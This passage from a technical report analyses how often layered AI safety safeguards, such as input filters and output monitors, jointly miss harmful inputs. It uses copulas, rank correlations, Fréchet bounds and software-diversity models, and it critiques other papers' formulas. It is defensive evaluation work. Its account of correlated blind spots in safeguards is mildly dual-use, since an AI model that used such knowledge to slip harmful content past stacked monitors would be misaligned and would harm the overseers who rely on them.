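|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi at most 0.2 | 20.8 | 0.20 | 20.8% | 32.6 |
| Conditional miss rate at most 10% | 10 | 0.09 | 10% | 12.1 |
| Odds ratio at most 10 | 8.5 | 0.08 | 8.5% | 10 |

Limiting phi to 0.2 allows more than twice as many joint misses as limiting the odds ratio to 10, even though the phi limit sounds stricter.

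### Carrying a result to other miss rates

When the miss rates are fixed, testers can use whichever measure is most convenient, because each row of the table could be restated using the measure in any column. But the choice matters when they apply a result from settings where misses are common to settings where they are rare, because they have to assume that one of the measures stays the same.

The odds ratio has the advantage of staying the same when a row or column of a two-by-two table is multiplied by a positive number and the table is then rescaled to sum to one (*On Suspicious Coincidences and Pointwise Mutual Information*, 2022). The multiplier appears in both the numerator and the denominator, so it cancels. *Comparing measures of association in 2x2 probability tables* (Hasenclever and Scholz, 2013) uses this property to compare how other measures shift with the row and column totals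 while the odds ratio stays fixed.

This matters when testers deliberately collect one safeguard's misses. Suppose A and B each miss 100 of 10,000 harmful inputs, including 10 that both miss. Phi is 0.09 and the odds ratio is 12.1. To save money, a tester runs B on all 100 of A's misses but on only 100 randomly chosen inputs that A caught. In this sample, phi is expected to be about 0.20, although nothing about the safeguards has changed. The odds ratio is still 12.1, and B still misses 10% of what A missed.

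A change in the miss rates is harder to deal with. Suppose two safeguards each miss 10% of a test set, with a phi of 0.43. That is about the median that *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* reports for pairs of language-model judges under its stricter definition of a miss. Both safeguards then miss the same 4.87% of the inputs, and their odds ratio is about 15.7. The predictions below, for when each safeguard misses only 1%, are calculated from the formulas, not measured.

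| Measure held fixed | Its value when each misses 10% | Predicted joint misses per 10,000 when each misses 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Odds ratio | 15.7 | 12 |
| Phi | 0.43 | 44 |
| Conditional miss rate | 48.7% | 49 |

The predictions differ by a factor of four, and which one is right depends on why the miss rates fell. Suppose that both safeguards miss only inputs of one hard kind, and that these inputs were ten times as common in the test set as in real traffic. In real traffic, both miss rates and the joint miss rate are then a tenth of their test values. The conditional miss rate stays at 48.7%, so the joint miss rate is 49 in 10,000, and the odds ratio rises from 15.7 to about 182. A developer who held the odds ratio fixed would have predicted a joint miss rate of 12 in 10,000.

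If the miss rates fell because operators made the thresholds stricter, all three measures could change. As with the direction of dependence, inferring anything about a strict setting from a result at a lax one requires an assumption that links the two. For example, if A and B each still miss 100 of 10,000 inputs, they could miss the same 100 or have no misses in common.

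## Why does a rank correlation between scores say little about rare joint misses?

Suppose safeguards A and B each give a suspicion score to the same 10,000 harmful inputs, and the same 100 inputs score lowest on both. Within those 100, and within the other 9,900, the two scores are unrelated. If operators set the thresholds so that each safeguard misses 1% of the inputs, both miss the same 100, so the joint miss rate is 1%, its Fréchet upper limit.

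A developer who compared the two rankings would see almost no sign of this, because Spearman's rho is about 0.03 and Kendall's tau is about 0.02. Both measures are 0 for independent scores and 1 for identical rankings, so most people would conclude from these values that the scores are nearly independent.

### How rho and tau measure agreement

To calculate rho, replace each input's two scores by its ranks, expressed as fractions $U$ and $V$ between 0 and 1. Spearman's rho is the ordinary correlation between $U$ and $V$. Rockel (2026), in *Kendall and Spearman bounds for Chatterjee's rank correlation under positive dependence*, writes it in terms of the copula, and *Bivariate distributions with ordered marginals* (2019) gives an equivalent form as an average:

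$$\rho = 12\int_0^1\!\!\int_0^1 \bigl(C(u,v) - uv\bigr)\,du\,dv = 12\,\mathrm{E}[UV] - 3.$$

The integral applies Hoeffding's covariance formula to ranks, so it gives every pair of thresholds equal weight. Pairs at which each safeguard misses at most 1% make up only one ten-thousandth of the area.

Kendall's tau compares inputs two at a time. A pair of inputs is concordant if both scores rank the same one lower, and discordant if the scores rank them in opposite orders. Tau is the probability that a randomly drawn pair is concordant minus the probability that it is discordant.

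In the example, let $p$ be the share of inputs in the low-scoring group. Two inputs from different groups are always concordant, and the chance of drawing such a pair is $2p(1-p)$. Two inputs from the same group are as likely to be discordant as concordant, so their chances cancel in $\tau$. So $\tau = 2p(1-p)$, which is 0.0198 when $p$ is 1%. Rockel proves the general version, for any number of groups arranged this way.

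For rho, both ranks average $p/2$ in the low group and $(1+p)/2$ in the rest. Since the ranks are unrelated within each group, the average of $UV$ there is the product of the two averages, and

$$\rho = 12\left[p\cdot\frac{p^2}{4} + (1-p)\frac{(1+p)^2}{4}\right] - 3 = 3p(1-p),$$

or 0.0297 when $p$ is 1%.

These scores are positively quadrant dependent, so the low correlations do not come from positive dependence at some thresholds cancelling negative dependence at others. A different rank measure would not help much. Rockel shows that Chatterjee's rank correlation, which measures how far one variable determines another, has the same value as tau here. If a third safeguard also shared the low group, every pair would still have a rho of 0.03, but all three safeguards would miss the same 1 in 100 inputs.

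The formulas also show why testers should leave harmless inputs out of the calculation. Suppose half of a test set is harmless, both safeguards score every harmful input above every harmless one, and their scores are independent within each half. Setting $p$ to one half then gives a rho of 0.75 and a tau of 0.5, but only because both safeguards can tell harmful inputs from harmless ones.

### The joint miss rates that a rank correlation allows

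The example might be unusual, so we work out every joint miss rate that a given rank correlation allows. For tau, we can do this from the two-by-two table of misses and catches. If both safeguards miss one input and catch another, the two inputs are always concordant, because both scores are lower for the missed input. An input that only A misses is always discordant with one that only B misses.

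If each safeguard has miss rate $p$ and the joint miss rate is $j$, the share that both catch is $1-2p+j$, and each safeguard alone misses a share $p-j$. The chance of drawing a joint miss and a joint catch is therefore $2j(1-2p+j)$, and the chance of drawing one miss unique to each safeguard is $2(p-j)^2$. Even if all other pairs were discordant, tau could not fall below the left side of the next formula. Even if all other pairs were concordant, it could not rise above the right side:

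$$4j(1-2p+j) - 1 \;\le\; \tau \;\le\; 1 - 4(p-j)^2.$$

Kokol Bukovšek, Košir and colleagues (2019), in *Relation between Blomqvist's beta and other measures of concordance of copulas*, restate results that give these limits and the corresponding ones for rho:

$$6j(1-2p+j)(1-2p+2j) - 1 \;\le\; \rho \;\le\; 1 - 12(p-j)^3.$$

The smallest and largest copulas with $C(p,p) = j$ attain these limits, because both rho and tau rise whenever the copula rises everywhere. Inverting the inequalities gives the range of $j$ for a known rank correlation. *Spearman's footrule and Gini's gamma* (2020), by the same researchers, attributes the bounds for a known rho or tau to earlier work by Nelsen and his co-authors.

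Setting $j = p$ shows that complete overlap remains possible unless

$$\rho < -1 + 6p(1-p) \quad\text{or}\quad \tau < -1 + 4p(1-p).$$

For two miss rates of 1%, these thresholds are about −0.94 and −0.96. Rho and tau reach them if we keep the two groups from the opening example but B ranks the inputs inside each group in the opposite order to A. The two rankings then put almost every pair of inputs in opposite order, yet both safeguards miss the same 100. Gradually mixing this arrangement with identical rankings gives every higher value of rho and tau, and the overlap stays complete throughout.

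At the opposite extreme, $j = 0$, the safeguards never miss the same input. This is possible as long as rho is at most $1-12p^3$ and tau is at most $1-4p^2$. When each safeguard misses 1% of inputs, these limits are 0.999988 and 0.9996. Among 10,000 inputs, both limits are reached when the 100 that rank lowest on A are the next-lowest 100 on B, and vice versa, while the other 9,800 are in the same order on both. The rankings are then almost identical, even though no input is in the lowest 1% of both.

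So for the two safeguards that each miss 1%, knowing that tau has any given value from −0.96 to 0.9996 does not narrow the Fréchet interval of 0 to 100 joint misses per 10,000 harmful inputs. Even a tau of −0.98 would lower the upper bound only to 51.

Knowing that the scores are positively quadrant dependent helps in principle. The gap $C(u,v)-uv$ is then never negative, so a rho of exactly zero would prove independence. Combining this condition with the smallest copula that has complete overlap at 1% gives a minimum rho of about 0.0025 for complete overlap, so a lower rho would rule it out. But an estimate of rho from 10,000 inputs has a sampling error of about 0.01, four times that minimum.

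### Miss rates at which rank correlation starts to matter

If rho is zero, complete overlap is impossible when $6p(1-p)$ exceeds 1, which happens when each safeguard misses more than 21.1% of harmful inputs. If tau is zero, complete overlap is always possible, because $4p(1-p)$ cannot exceed 1. The table gives the miss rate above which each correlation value excludes one end of the Fréchet interval, assuming both safeguards have the same miss rate of at most 50%. "Never" means there is no such miss rate in that range.

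| Value of rho or tau | Rho excludes complete overlap | Tau excludes complete overlap | Rho excludes zero overlap | Tau excludes zero overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | above 9.2% | above 14.6% | never | never |
| 0 | above 21.1% | never | above 43.7% | never |
| 0.5 | never | never | above 34.7% | above 35.4% |
| 0.9 | never | never | above 20.3% | above 15.8% |

Past these points, the gain is small at first. If two safeguards each miss 30% of attacks and rho is zero, they could still both miss up to 26.7% of attacks, compared with 9% under independence. Rank correlation might therefore help somewhat with weak filters that each miss a third of attacks, but not with safeguards that rarely miss.

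In a joint normal distribution, the correlation determines the whole dependence between two variables, which is probably why people assume that a low correlation means few joint extremes. *Correlation and Dependence in Risk Management* (Embrechts, McNeil and Straumann, 1999) traces several common mistakes in finance to the assumption that properties of the normal distribution and its close relatives hold for other distributions. A rho of 0.03 would imply few joint misses if the scores had the copula of a joint normal distribution, but that conclusion would come mostly from the choice of copula family.

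### A joint test at a laxer setting

A joint miss rate at one well-chosen pair of thresholds is much more useful than an average over all of them. Suppose a tester finds that 0.4% of harmful inputs score in the lowest 5% on both A and B, so $C(0.05, 0.05) = 0.004$. Any input in the lowest 1% on both scores is also in the lowest 5% on both, so the joint miss rate at the strict setting cannot exceed 0.4%. This lowers the upper bound from 100 to 40 joint misses per 10,000 harmful inputs. This bound requires no assumption about the form or direction of the dependence.

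The general rule, which Tankov (2010), in *Improved Frechet bounds and model-free pricing of multi-asset options*, cites as well known, applies when the copula has a known value $\theta$ at one point $(a,b)$. Writing $x^+$ for $x$ when it is positive and for zero otherwise,

$$C(u,v) \le \min\bigl(u,\; v,\; \theta + (u-a)^+ + (v-b)^+\bigr),$$

$$C(u,v) \ge \max\bigl(0,\; u+v-1,\; \theta - (a-u)^+ - (b-v)^+\bigr).$$

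Both right-hand sides are copulas, so neither bound can be improved when there are two scores and one known point. The limits for rho and tau come from the same two copulas.

The rule covers small changes to thresholds in either direction. If A and B each miss 1% of inputs, with 0.1% missed by both, and operators relax both thresholds so that each misses 1.2%, each safeguard gains new misses on 0.2% of inputs. In the worst case every new miss is a joint miss, so the joint miss rate is at most 0.1% + 0.2% + 0.2% = 0.5%.

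A test at a lax setting lowers the ceiling on joint misses at a strict setting only if the joint miss rate at the lax setting is below each safeguard's miss rate at the strict one. Two independent scores both fall in their lowest 10% on 1% of inputs, so testing at that setting would not lower the ceiling for safeguards that each miss 1%. A useful test with equal thresholds has to use a setting where each safeguard misses less than 10%, and with positive dependence the setting may have to be stricter still. In the earlier example, two safeguards each miss 10% at a lax setting and 3% together, so the ceiling when each misses 1% stays at 1%.

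Blomqvist's beta, another measure of agreement between rankings, depends on the copula only at the two medians, far from the rare misses: $\beta = 4C(\tfrac12, \tfrac12) - 1$. If two safeguards each miss 1% of inputs, beta lowers the ceiling on their joint miss rate only when it is below −0.96, which means that fewer than 1% of inputs fall in the lower half of both rankings. Knowing the copula only at the medians is therefore about as uninformative as knowing tau.

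Financial analysts also have little evidence about extremes. *Bounds on Capital Requirements For Bivariate Risk with Given Marginals* (Bernard, Liu and colleagues, 2013) considers an insurer with plenty of data on how its losses move together in normal years but very little from market crashes. The paper assumes the copula is known when both of its arguments lie in the middle 90% of their ranges, and leaves it unspecified elsewhere.

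Even if we knew the two safeguards' joint miss rate at every pair of thresholds where each misses between 5% and 95%, and it always equalled the product of their individual miss rates, the joint miss rate when each misses 1% could still be anything from 0 to 25 in 10,000. The upper limit is $0.05^2$, the joint miss rate at the strictest setting with data, and is 25 times the rate under independence when each misses 1%. It is still a quarter of the Fréchet limit, which is a tighter bound than any realistic value of rho or tau provides.

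### Several settings and more than two safeguards

A tester with results from several pairs of thresholds can apply the rule to each pair and keep the lowest ceiling and the highest floor. Tankov shows that these combined limits are valid but may no longer describe scores that could exist.

In his example, two scores never both fall in their lowest third, and both fall in their lowest two thirds on a third of inputs. The combined ceilings are zero where both thresholds are at one third, and a third at each of the other three combinations of one third and two thirds. If all four ceilings held at once, the share of inputs with both scores in the middle third would be

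$$\tfrac13 - \tfrac13 - \tfrac13 + 0 = -\tfrac13,$$

which is impossible. Different pairs of scores might still reach the ceilings one at a time. But *Marginal and dependence uncertainty* gives a counterexample with two variables in which, at some point, no joint distribution that fits the known values comes arbitrarily close to the ceiling. A developer who relies on such a ceiling is safe, but may be overestimating the worst case.

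Testers can avoid this problem by using a full grid, in which the known points include every combination of the chosen settings for A with the chosen settings for B. Bernard and her colleagues prove that both combined limits are then copulas. Getting such a grid takes little effort if testers keep the scores and not just the block-or-allow decisions, because they can then apply any pair of thresholds to the same test run.

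*Improved Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds on d-copulas and applications in model-free finance* (Lux and Papapantoleon, 2016) extends the rule to three or more safeguards by adding a term for each extra score. If three safeguards each miss 1% of harmful inputs, and all three scores fall in their lowest 5% on 0.1% of those inputs, then at most 0.1% of harmful inputs get past all three. These limits are valid, but outside a few trivial cases they are not copulas, so a real stack may not be able to reach them.

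This can happen even when the copula is known at only one point. Lux and Papapantoleon consider three scores that all fall in their lower halves on one eighth of inputs, as they would if they were independent. If the resulting floor were the actual copula, the share of inputs with all three ranks between 0.45 and 0.5 would be −1/40, which is impossible.

Tests that cover only some of the safeguards can also limit the estimate for the whole stack. The stack's miss rate can't exceed the lowest miss rate of any single safeguard, or the lowest joint miss rate of any pair. If the three pairs among safeguards A, B and C jointly miss at most 40, 60 and 70 inputs per 10,000, all three together miss at most 40. Adding C to A and B therefore lowers the ceiling only if C shares fewer misses with A or with B than A and B share with each other.

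## What does assuming a copula family add?

Suppose safeguards A and B each miss 1% of harmful inputs, and a tester finds a Kendall's tau of 1/3 between the suspicion scores they give those inputs. That tau alone allows any joint miss rate from 0 to 1%. If the tester also assumes a copula family, the tau determines a single joint miss rate.

In a one-parameter family, each value of the parameter $\theta$ corresponds to one value of tau. The tester therefore finds the $\theta$ that matches the observed tau and evaluates the formula at the two miss rates.

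### From a tau of 1/3 to a joint miss rate

The Clayton family needs the least arithmetic. Genest and Neslehova (2007), in *A Primer on Copulas for Count Data*, give its formula and its tau, which is $\theta/(\theta+2)$. A tau of 1/3 therefore means $\theta = 1$, and

$$C(u,v) = \bigl(u^{-\theta} + v^{-\theta} - 1\bigr)^{-1/\theta}, \qquad C(0.01, 0.01) = \frac{1}{100 + 100 - 1} = 0.0050.$$

In the Gumbel family, tau is $1 - 1/\theta$, so $\theta = 1.5$. When both miss rates equal $p$, the formula reduces to a power of $p$:

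$$C(u,v) = \exp\Bigl(-\bigl[(-\ln u)^\theta + (-\ln v)^\theta\bigr]^{1/\theta}\Bigr), \qquad C(0.01, 0.01) = 0.01^{\,2^{1/\theta}} = 0.01^{1.587} = 0.00067.$$

The Gumbel formula ties the highest scores together more tightly than the lowest, so it matters which way the scores run. If a developer fits it to scores that are high for harmless-looking inputs, the suspicion scores have a Gumbel copula with its tails reversed:

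$$u + v - 1 + C(1-u, 1-v) = 0.02 - 1 + 0.99^{1.587} = 0.0042.$$

For the Frank family, a numerical search gives $\theta = 3.306$, and

$$C(u,v) = -\frac1\theta \ln\!\left(1 + \frac{(e^{-\theta u}-1)(e^{-\theta v}-1)}{e^{-\theta}-1}\right), \qquad C(0.01,0.01) = -\frac{1}{3.306}\ln\!\left(1 - \frac{0.0325^2}{0.963}\right) = 0.00033.$$

The Gaussian family consists of the copulas of joint normal distributions, and its parameter is their correlation $r$. A tau of 1/3 means $r = \sin(\pi\tau/2) = 0.5$. A standard normal variable falls below −2.326 with probability 1%, so the joint miss rate is the probability that two such variables with correlation 0.5 both do:

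$$\Phi_2(-2.326, -2.326;\; 0.5) = 0.0013.$$

### Tail dependence

These copulas differ most in how they treat the inputs that both safeguards find least suspicious. When each safeguard misses a share $t$ of harmful inputs, B's conditional miss rate among A's misses is $C(t,t)/t$. The limit of this ratio as $t$ goes to zero is the lower tail dependence of the two scores:

$$\lambda = \lim_{t \to 0} \frac{C(t,t)}{t}.$$

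If $\lambda$ is zero, the share of each safeguard's misses that the other also misses approaches zero as operators make both thresholds stricter. If $\lambda$ is 0.5, that share approaches one half, even as both miss rates fall toward zero.

In the table, the five middle rows all have a tau of 1/3. Independence and the Fréchet upper limit are there for comparison.

| Copula | Joint miss rate when each misses 1% | B's conditional miss rate when each misses 1% | The same when each misses 0.1% | Tail dependence |
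|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | 0.0001 | 1% | 0.1% | 0 |
| Frank | 0.00033 | 3.3% | 0.34% | 0 |
| Gumbel | 0.00067 | 6.7% | 1.7% | 0 |
| Gaussian | 0.0013 | 13% | 5.4% | 0 |
| Gumbel, tails reversed | 0.0042 | 42% | 41% | 0.41 |
| Clayton | 0.0050 | 50% | 50% | 0.50 |
| Fréchet upper limit | 0.01 | 100% | 100% | 1 |

Changing the copula family from Frank to Clayton, with the same tau and the same miss rates, raises the joint miss rate fifteenfold, from about 3 in 10,000 to 50 in 10,000. When each safeguard misses only 0.1%, the joint miss rates under the two families differ by a factor of almost 150. Reversing the direction of the scores before fitting a Gumbel copula changes the joint miss rate by a factor of six.

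All the precision in the five middle rows comes from the choice of family. Some families settle the matter before anyone looks at the data. The Farlie–Gumbel–Morgenstern family, which Genest and Neslehova use as an illustration, is

$$C(u,v) = uv + \theta\,uv(1-u)(1-v), \qquad -1 \le \theta \le 1.$$

If two safeguards each have a miss rate of 1%, the Farlie–Gumbel–Morgenstern copula cannot give a joint miss rate above 2 in 10,000. Its Kendall's tau is $2\theta/9$, and $\theta$ is at most 1, so tau cannot reach 1/3.

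Two copulas can have the same correlation matrix but different tail dependence. The textbook chapter *Copulas* describes the t-copula, a close relative of the Gaussian copula with a second parameter, degrees of freedom, that affects tail dependence. At a correlation of 0.5, tau is 1/3 for both copulas, but a t-copula with two degrees of freedom has a tail dependence of 0.39, while the Gaussian copula has none.

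### Why block-or-allow results cannot choose the family

Running both safeguards on the same inputs and counting misses determines the copula's value only at $(p,q)$. As Genest and Neslehova point out, any copula with $C(p,q) = j$ fits such results, so they don't settle which family to choose.

To fit a family, the tester solves $C_\theta(p,q) = j$ for $\theta$. The fit is perfect if the family can reach $j$. Pohle and colleagues note that any two-by-two table whose joint rate lies strictly between the Fréchet limits corresponds to exactly one normal correlation, the tetrachoric correlation, so the Gaussian family can always fit such a table perfectly. A perfect fit is therefore no evidence that the scores have a Gaussian copula. The test can only rule out a family whose range excludes the result. For example, five joint misses in 10,000 would tend to rule out the Farlie–Gumbel–Morgenstern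 family.

At the thresholds where the tester measured $j$, the fitted family just returns $j$. It adds information only at other thresholds, where different families give different estimates. In the earlier example, two safeguards each miss 10% of harmful inputs at a lax setting, and both miss the same 3%. Each family below reproduces that result exactly.

| Family fitted to the lax setting | Predicted joint misses per 10,000 when each misses 1% |
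|---|---|
| Frank | 4 |
| Gumbel | 9 |
| Gaussian | 11 |
| Clayton | 21 |
| Gumbel, tails reversed | 24 |

A larger test at the lax setting would not help tell the families apart, because they agree there. Without assuming a family, the test result is consistent with any figure from 0 to 100. The families also rank differently here than in the earlier table, where Clayton gave the highest figure, so no single family is always the cautious choice.

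Testers should also avoid calculating tau from block-or-allow results and converting it into $\theta$. Nearly all pairs of inputs are then ties, which count as neither concordant nor discordant. Suppose the scores follow the Clayton copula with $\theta = 1$, so that two safeguards that each miss 1% of inputs miss 50 in 10,000 together. The tau of the block-or-allow results is $2(j - pq)$, or about 0.01. Treating this as the tau of the scores gives a $\theta$ of 0.02 and a joint miss rate of 1.5 in 10,000, which is too low by a factor of more than 30.

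Genest and Neslehova demonstrate the same problem with counts. They drew 10,000 samples of 100 pairs from a Clayton model with $\theta = 2$ and counts that averaged 1 and 2. Estimates of $\theta$ from the plain tau averaged 1.26, while two standard corrections for ties gave averages of 4.36 and 2.21. For yes/no data, they show that matching the observed joint rate directly recovers $\theta$ if the assumed family is right.

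Researchers who analyse test answers often assume the Gaussian family. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026), for example, treats each right or wrong answer as a hidden normal variable falling above or below a threshold, and uses this assumption to estimate the correlation between each pair of questions. According to *Partial Identification of Latent Correlations with Binary Data*, analysts often make this assumption for practical rather than substantive reasons, and the estimate may differ substantially from the true correlation. Researchers at BI, a Norwegian business school, find that even graded answers reveal little about the hidden correlations unless there are impractically many grades or the analyst already knows a lot about the hidden distribution.

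### What the scores add

A tester who keeps each input's scores on both safeguards can check whether a copula family fits. With 10,000 harmful inputs and a tau of 1/3, the expected number that fall in the lowest 5% on both safeguards is 74 under the Frank copula, 86 under Gumbel, 122 under Gaussian, 218 under reversed Gumbel and 256 under Clayton. Chance moves these counts by roughly 10 to 15, so the tester could easily tell Clayton from Gaussian. The tester could not reliably tell Frank from Gumbel from these counts alone, though the rankings of the other inputs would help.

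Stricter thresholds leave few inputs to compare. The lowest 0.1% of each ranking contains only 10 of the 10,000 inputs. The Clayton copula predicts that the two rankings share five of these, and the Gaussian copula predicts about 0.5. No finite test can measure tail dependence itself, because it is a limit as the threshold approaches zero.

A good fit at higher miss rates does not determine how often both safeguards miss at lower ones. Even if the copula were exactly Gaussian wherever each safeguard misses at least 1%, the joint misses when each misses 0.1% could be anywhere from 0 to 10 per 10,000, while the Gaussian formula predicts 0.5. Extending the formula to 0.1% requires a reason to think that whatever makes moderately hard inputs hard for both safeguards also applies to the hardest ones.

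### Formulas that interpolate

Some analysts skip the scores and put a "correlation" straight into a formula for the joint rate. Ferson and colleagues compare two such formulas for events with probabilities 0.29 and 0.22 and a nominal correlation of 0.2. The phi formula gives a joint probability of 0.101, while the one based on the Frank family gives 0.0695. Independence would give 0.0638.

The gap comes more from how the correlation is scaled than from the Frank family itself. In their version, the correlation $r$ only sets the parameter, through $\theta = -\ln \tan(\pi(1-r)/4)$. Setting $r$ to 0.2 gives a $\theta$ of 0.32, which corresponds to a tau of only 0.035 and, for these two events, a phi of 0.03. For two safeguards that each miss 1%, the phi formula at 0.2 gives 20.8 joint misses per 10,000 and the Frank formula gives 1.2. If someone quotes a correlation of 0.2 without saying which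 formula they mean, the number of joint misses could therefore differ by a factor of 18.

*CivicShield*'s interpolation from the product towards the worst layer's miss rate is geometric. With a correlation factor $k$ between 0 and 1, its formula for two safeguards is

$$j = (pq)^{1-k}\,\max(p,q)^{k}.$$

With two miss rates of 1% and $k = 0.3$, the formula gives 0.0004, whereas a phi of 0.3 gives 0.0031, almost eight times as much. The paper calls the formula a heuristic. A correlation estimated from test results in the usual way can't be used as its correlation factor.

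The formula also implicitly assumes no lower tail dependence for any $k$ below 1. When both miss rates equal $p$, the probability that one safeguard misses given that the other has missed is $p^{1-k}$, which goes to zero as the safeguards improve. Replacing the larger miss rate with the smaller would make the formula a genuine copula, the Cuadras–Augé copula, but that has no lower tail dependence either. The percentages in the paper's sensitivity table also do not follow from the formula. For its four layers at $k$ = 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, the formula gives about 0.3%, 1.2% and 4.3%, but the table lists 0.8%, 3.5% and 8.2%.

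*CivicShield* goes on to propose an upper bound based on "feature overlap", $\omega$, which measures from 0 to 1 how much information two layers extract in common. For two layers, the bound is

$$j \le pq\,\exp\!\Bigl(\omega\sqrt{p(1-p)\,q(1-q)}\Bigr).$$

The bound can't be right. Two copies of the same classifier have an overlap of 1, and if each misses 1% of inputs, they miss the same 100 in every 10,000, but the bound allows only 1.01 shared misses. The error seems to be in how the bound uses the square root. In the exact formula for phi, the square root times phi is *added* to $pq$. Here the square root enters only through a factor very close to one that multiplies $pq$, so the bound stays near the value for independent classifiers whatever the overlap.

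### Staying close to a reference copula

Instead of trusting a family completely or not at all, an analyst can assume that it is approximately right. Lux and Papapantoleon (2016), in *Model-free bounds on Value-at-Risk using extreme value information and statistical distances*, derive limits that hold for every copula within a stated distance of a reference copula $C^*$. The limits are simplest for the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, the largest gap between two copulas at any pair of thresholds. If that gap is at most $\delta$, then

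$$\max\bigl(C^*(p,q) - \delta,\; p+q-1,\; 0\bigr) \;\le\; j \;\le\; \min\bigl(C^*(p,q) + \delta,\; p,\; q\bigr).$$

The next table applies this to two safeguards that each miss 1%, with the Gaussian copula at correlation 0.5 as the reference.

| Largest gap $\delta$ | Fewest joint misses per 10,000 | Most joint misses per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13 | 13 |
| 0.001 | 3 | 23 |
| 0.005 | 0 | 63 |
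| 0.01 | 0 | 100 |

The method makes the assumption visible by showing how much the answer depends on $\delta$. But $\delta$ must be well below the miss rates to be useful, and few analysts could defend a value that small. At equal thresholds, the Clayton and Gaussian copulas with a tau of 1/3 never differ by more than about 0.024. They would look much alike on a plot of the whole range, yet a $\delta$ of 0.024 does not narrow the Fréchet interval at miss rates of 1%.

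Lux and Papapantoleon suggest that $\delta$ could come from the gap that remains between the data and the best-fitting member of a family. With 10,000 inputs, sampling error alone is about 0.0025 at the two medians, and the largest error over all thresholds will be greater. Averaging the distance over all thresholds would be no better, for the same reason that Spearman's rho is no better.

Their financial examples have the same problem. The examples use three risks, with a t-copula with correlations of 0.6 as the reference, and bound the level that the largest of the three losses exceeds with a given small probability. With a $\delta$ of 0.005, the interval for the level exceeded 5% of the time is 24% narrower than with no information about dependence, but the interval for the level exceeded 1% of the time is only 9% narrower. The permitted gap stays the same size while the probabilities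 shrink, so the limits loosen at the small probabilities a safety analyst needs to bound. A developer could instead require a small gap only near the thresholds in use, but checking that would mean measuring the joint miss rate there, which would make the reference copula unnecessary.

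## Can knowing which inputs are hard tighten the limit?

A copula describes how often two safeguards both give an input a low score, but not why. The simplest explanation is that some harmful inputs are harder to catch than others. Most classifiers would probably catch a plain request for a bomb recipe, but many might miss it if it were spread over twenty innocent-looking messages.

Software engineers turned this idea into a theory in the 1980s to work out how often two programs written by separate teams for the same task would fail together. John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million test cases, and the versions failed together more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) reviews this experiment and the models that explain such results.

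### The Eckhardt–Lee model

Eckhardt and Lee's 1985 model treats writing a program as a random draw from the programs a given process could produce. For an AI safeguard, the process might be a training recipe, and the randomness might come from the order of the training data or from staff choices. The difficulty function $\theta(x)$ is the probability that a safeguard drawn this way misses harmful input $x$. If a developer followed the recipe 1,000 times and 300 of the resulting classifiers missed $x$, $\theta(x)$ would be about 0.3.

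The expected miss rate of one safeguard is the average difficulty, $p = \mathrm{E}[\theta(X)]$, where $X$ is a randomly chosen harmful input. If the process produces two safeguards independently, both miss input $x$ with probability $\theta(x)^2$. Averaging over inputs gives the expected joint miss rate:

$$\mathrm{E}[j] = \mathrm{E}[\theta(X)^2] = p^2 + \operatorname{Var}\theta(X).$$

Variance is never negative, so the expected joint miss rate is at least $p^2$, and it equals $p^2$ only if all inputs are equally hard. A miss by A is evidence that the input is hard, so B is more likely to miss it too, even though neither safeguard influences the other. Among inputs that A misses, B's average miss rate is $p + \operatorname{Var}\theta(X)/p$.

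All four difficulty functions in the next table have an average of 1%.

| Difficulty of the inputs | Expected joint misses per 10,000 |
|---|---|
| 1% for every input | 1 |
| 10% for a tenth of inputs, zero for the rest | 10 |
| 50% for one input in 50, zero for the rest | 50 |
| 100% for one input in 100, zero for the rest | 100 |

The expected joint miss rate can therefore be between the product and the Fréchet ceiling, depending on how concentrated the difficulty is. Concentration also limits the benefit of adding safeguards from the same process. In the third row, a third safeguard halves the expected joint misses to 25 in 10,000, and a fourth halves them again. If all inputs were equally hard, each added safeguard would cut the expected joint misses by a factor of 100.

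Littlewood and colleagues give an example with five possible inputs and four possible programs. A randomly drawn program fails 0.58% of the time. If two such programs failed independently, both would fail about 3 times in 100,000. Their expected joint failure rate is instead 0.37%, about 110 times as high, because all failures occur on the four inputs that together make up 1% of the traffic.

### Two processes with different weaknesses

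Stacks usually combine safeguards that come from different processes, such as refusal training and a separate classifier. Littlewood and Miller extended the model to this case in 1989 by giving each process its own difficulty function. If $p$ and $q$ are the average values of $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$, then

$$\mathrm{E}[j] = \mathrm{E}[\theta_A(X)\,\theta_B(X)] = pq + \operatorname{Cov}\bigl(\theta_A(X), \theta_B(X)\bigr).$$

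The covariance is negative if the inputs that are hard for one process tend to be easy for the other, as with the specialised text and image safeguards described earlier. Littlewood and Miller calculated a positive covariance for the Knight–Leveson programs and a negative one for programs from an experiment with deliberately planted errors. Littlewood and colleagues call the second example rather contrived and see no way to justify assuming a negative covariance in a real application.

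Using a different process for the second safeguard can still help when the covariance is positive. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the expected joint miss rate of a mixed pair is at most the geometric mean of the rates for a pair from process A and a pair from process B. If those two rates are equal, mixing does not increase the expected joint miss rate. But if process B is much worse, a mixed pair can miss more than a pair from process A does, even though the two processes have different weaknesses.

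Building safeguards on different principles doesn't guarantee independence either. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (1999), in *A note on reliability estimation of functionally diverse systems*, examine systems that do the same job in different ways, and call it "rather unrealistic" to claim that such systems fail independently. An AI example might be a filter that checks the user's request and a monitor that checks the model's answer, where an unfamiliar topic could be hard for both.

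An assessor who is only fairly sure that a pair of safeguards is no worse than independent needs a higher limit than the product of their miss rates, $p$ and $q$. *Conservative bounds for the pfd of a 1-out-of-2 software-based system* (Littlewood and Povyakalo, 2013) calculates that limit for a remaining doubt $d$. With probability $1-d$ the joint miss rate is at most $pq$, and otherwise it is at most the smaller of $p$ and $q$. If both miss rates are 1% and the assessor is 90% sure, the expected joint miss rate is at most 10.9 in 10,000, of which 10 come from the 10% doubt.

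### When the positive sign can fail

The expected dependence is positive or zero if two conditions hold. First, the covariance of the difficulty functions is not negative, which is always true when both safeguards come from the same process. Second, the safeguards' misses on any given input are independent or positively dependent.

Developers can break independence on a given input by testing. In the model of Popov and Littlewood (2004), in *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*, programmers run two programs on a set of tests and fix every fault that the tests reveal. If each program has its own independently drawn test set, the programs' failures on any given input remain independent. If they share a test set $T$, the probability that both fail on input $x$ is

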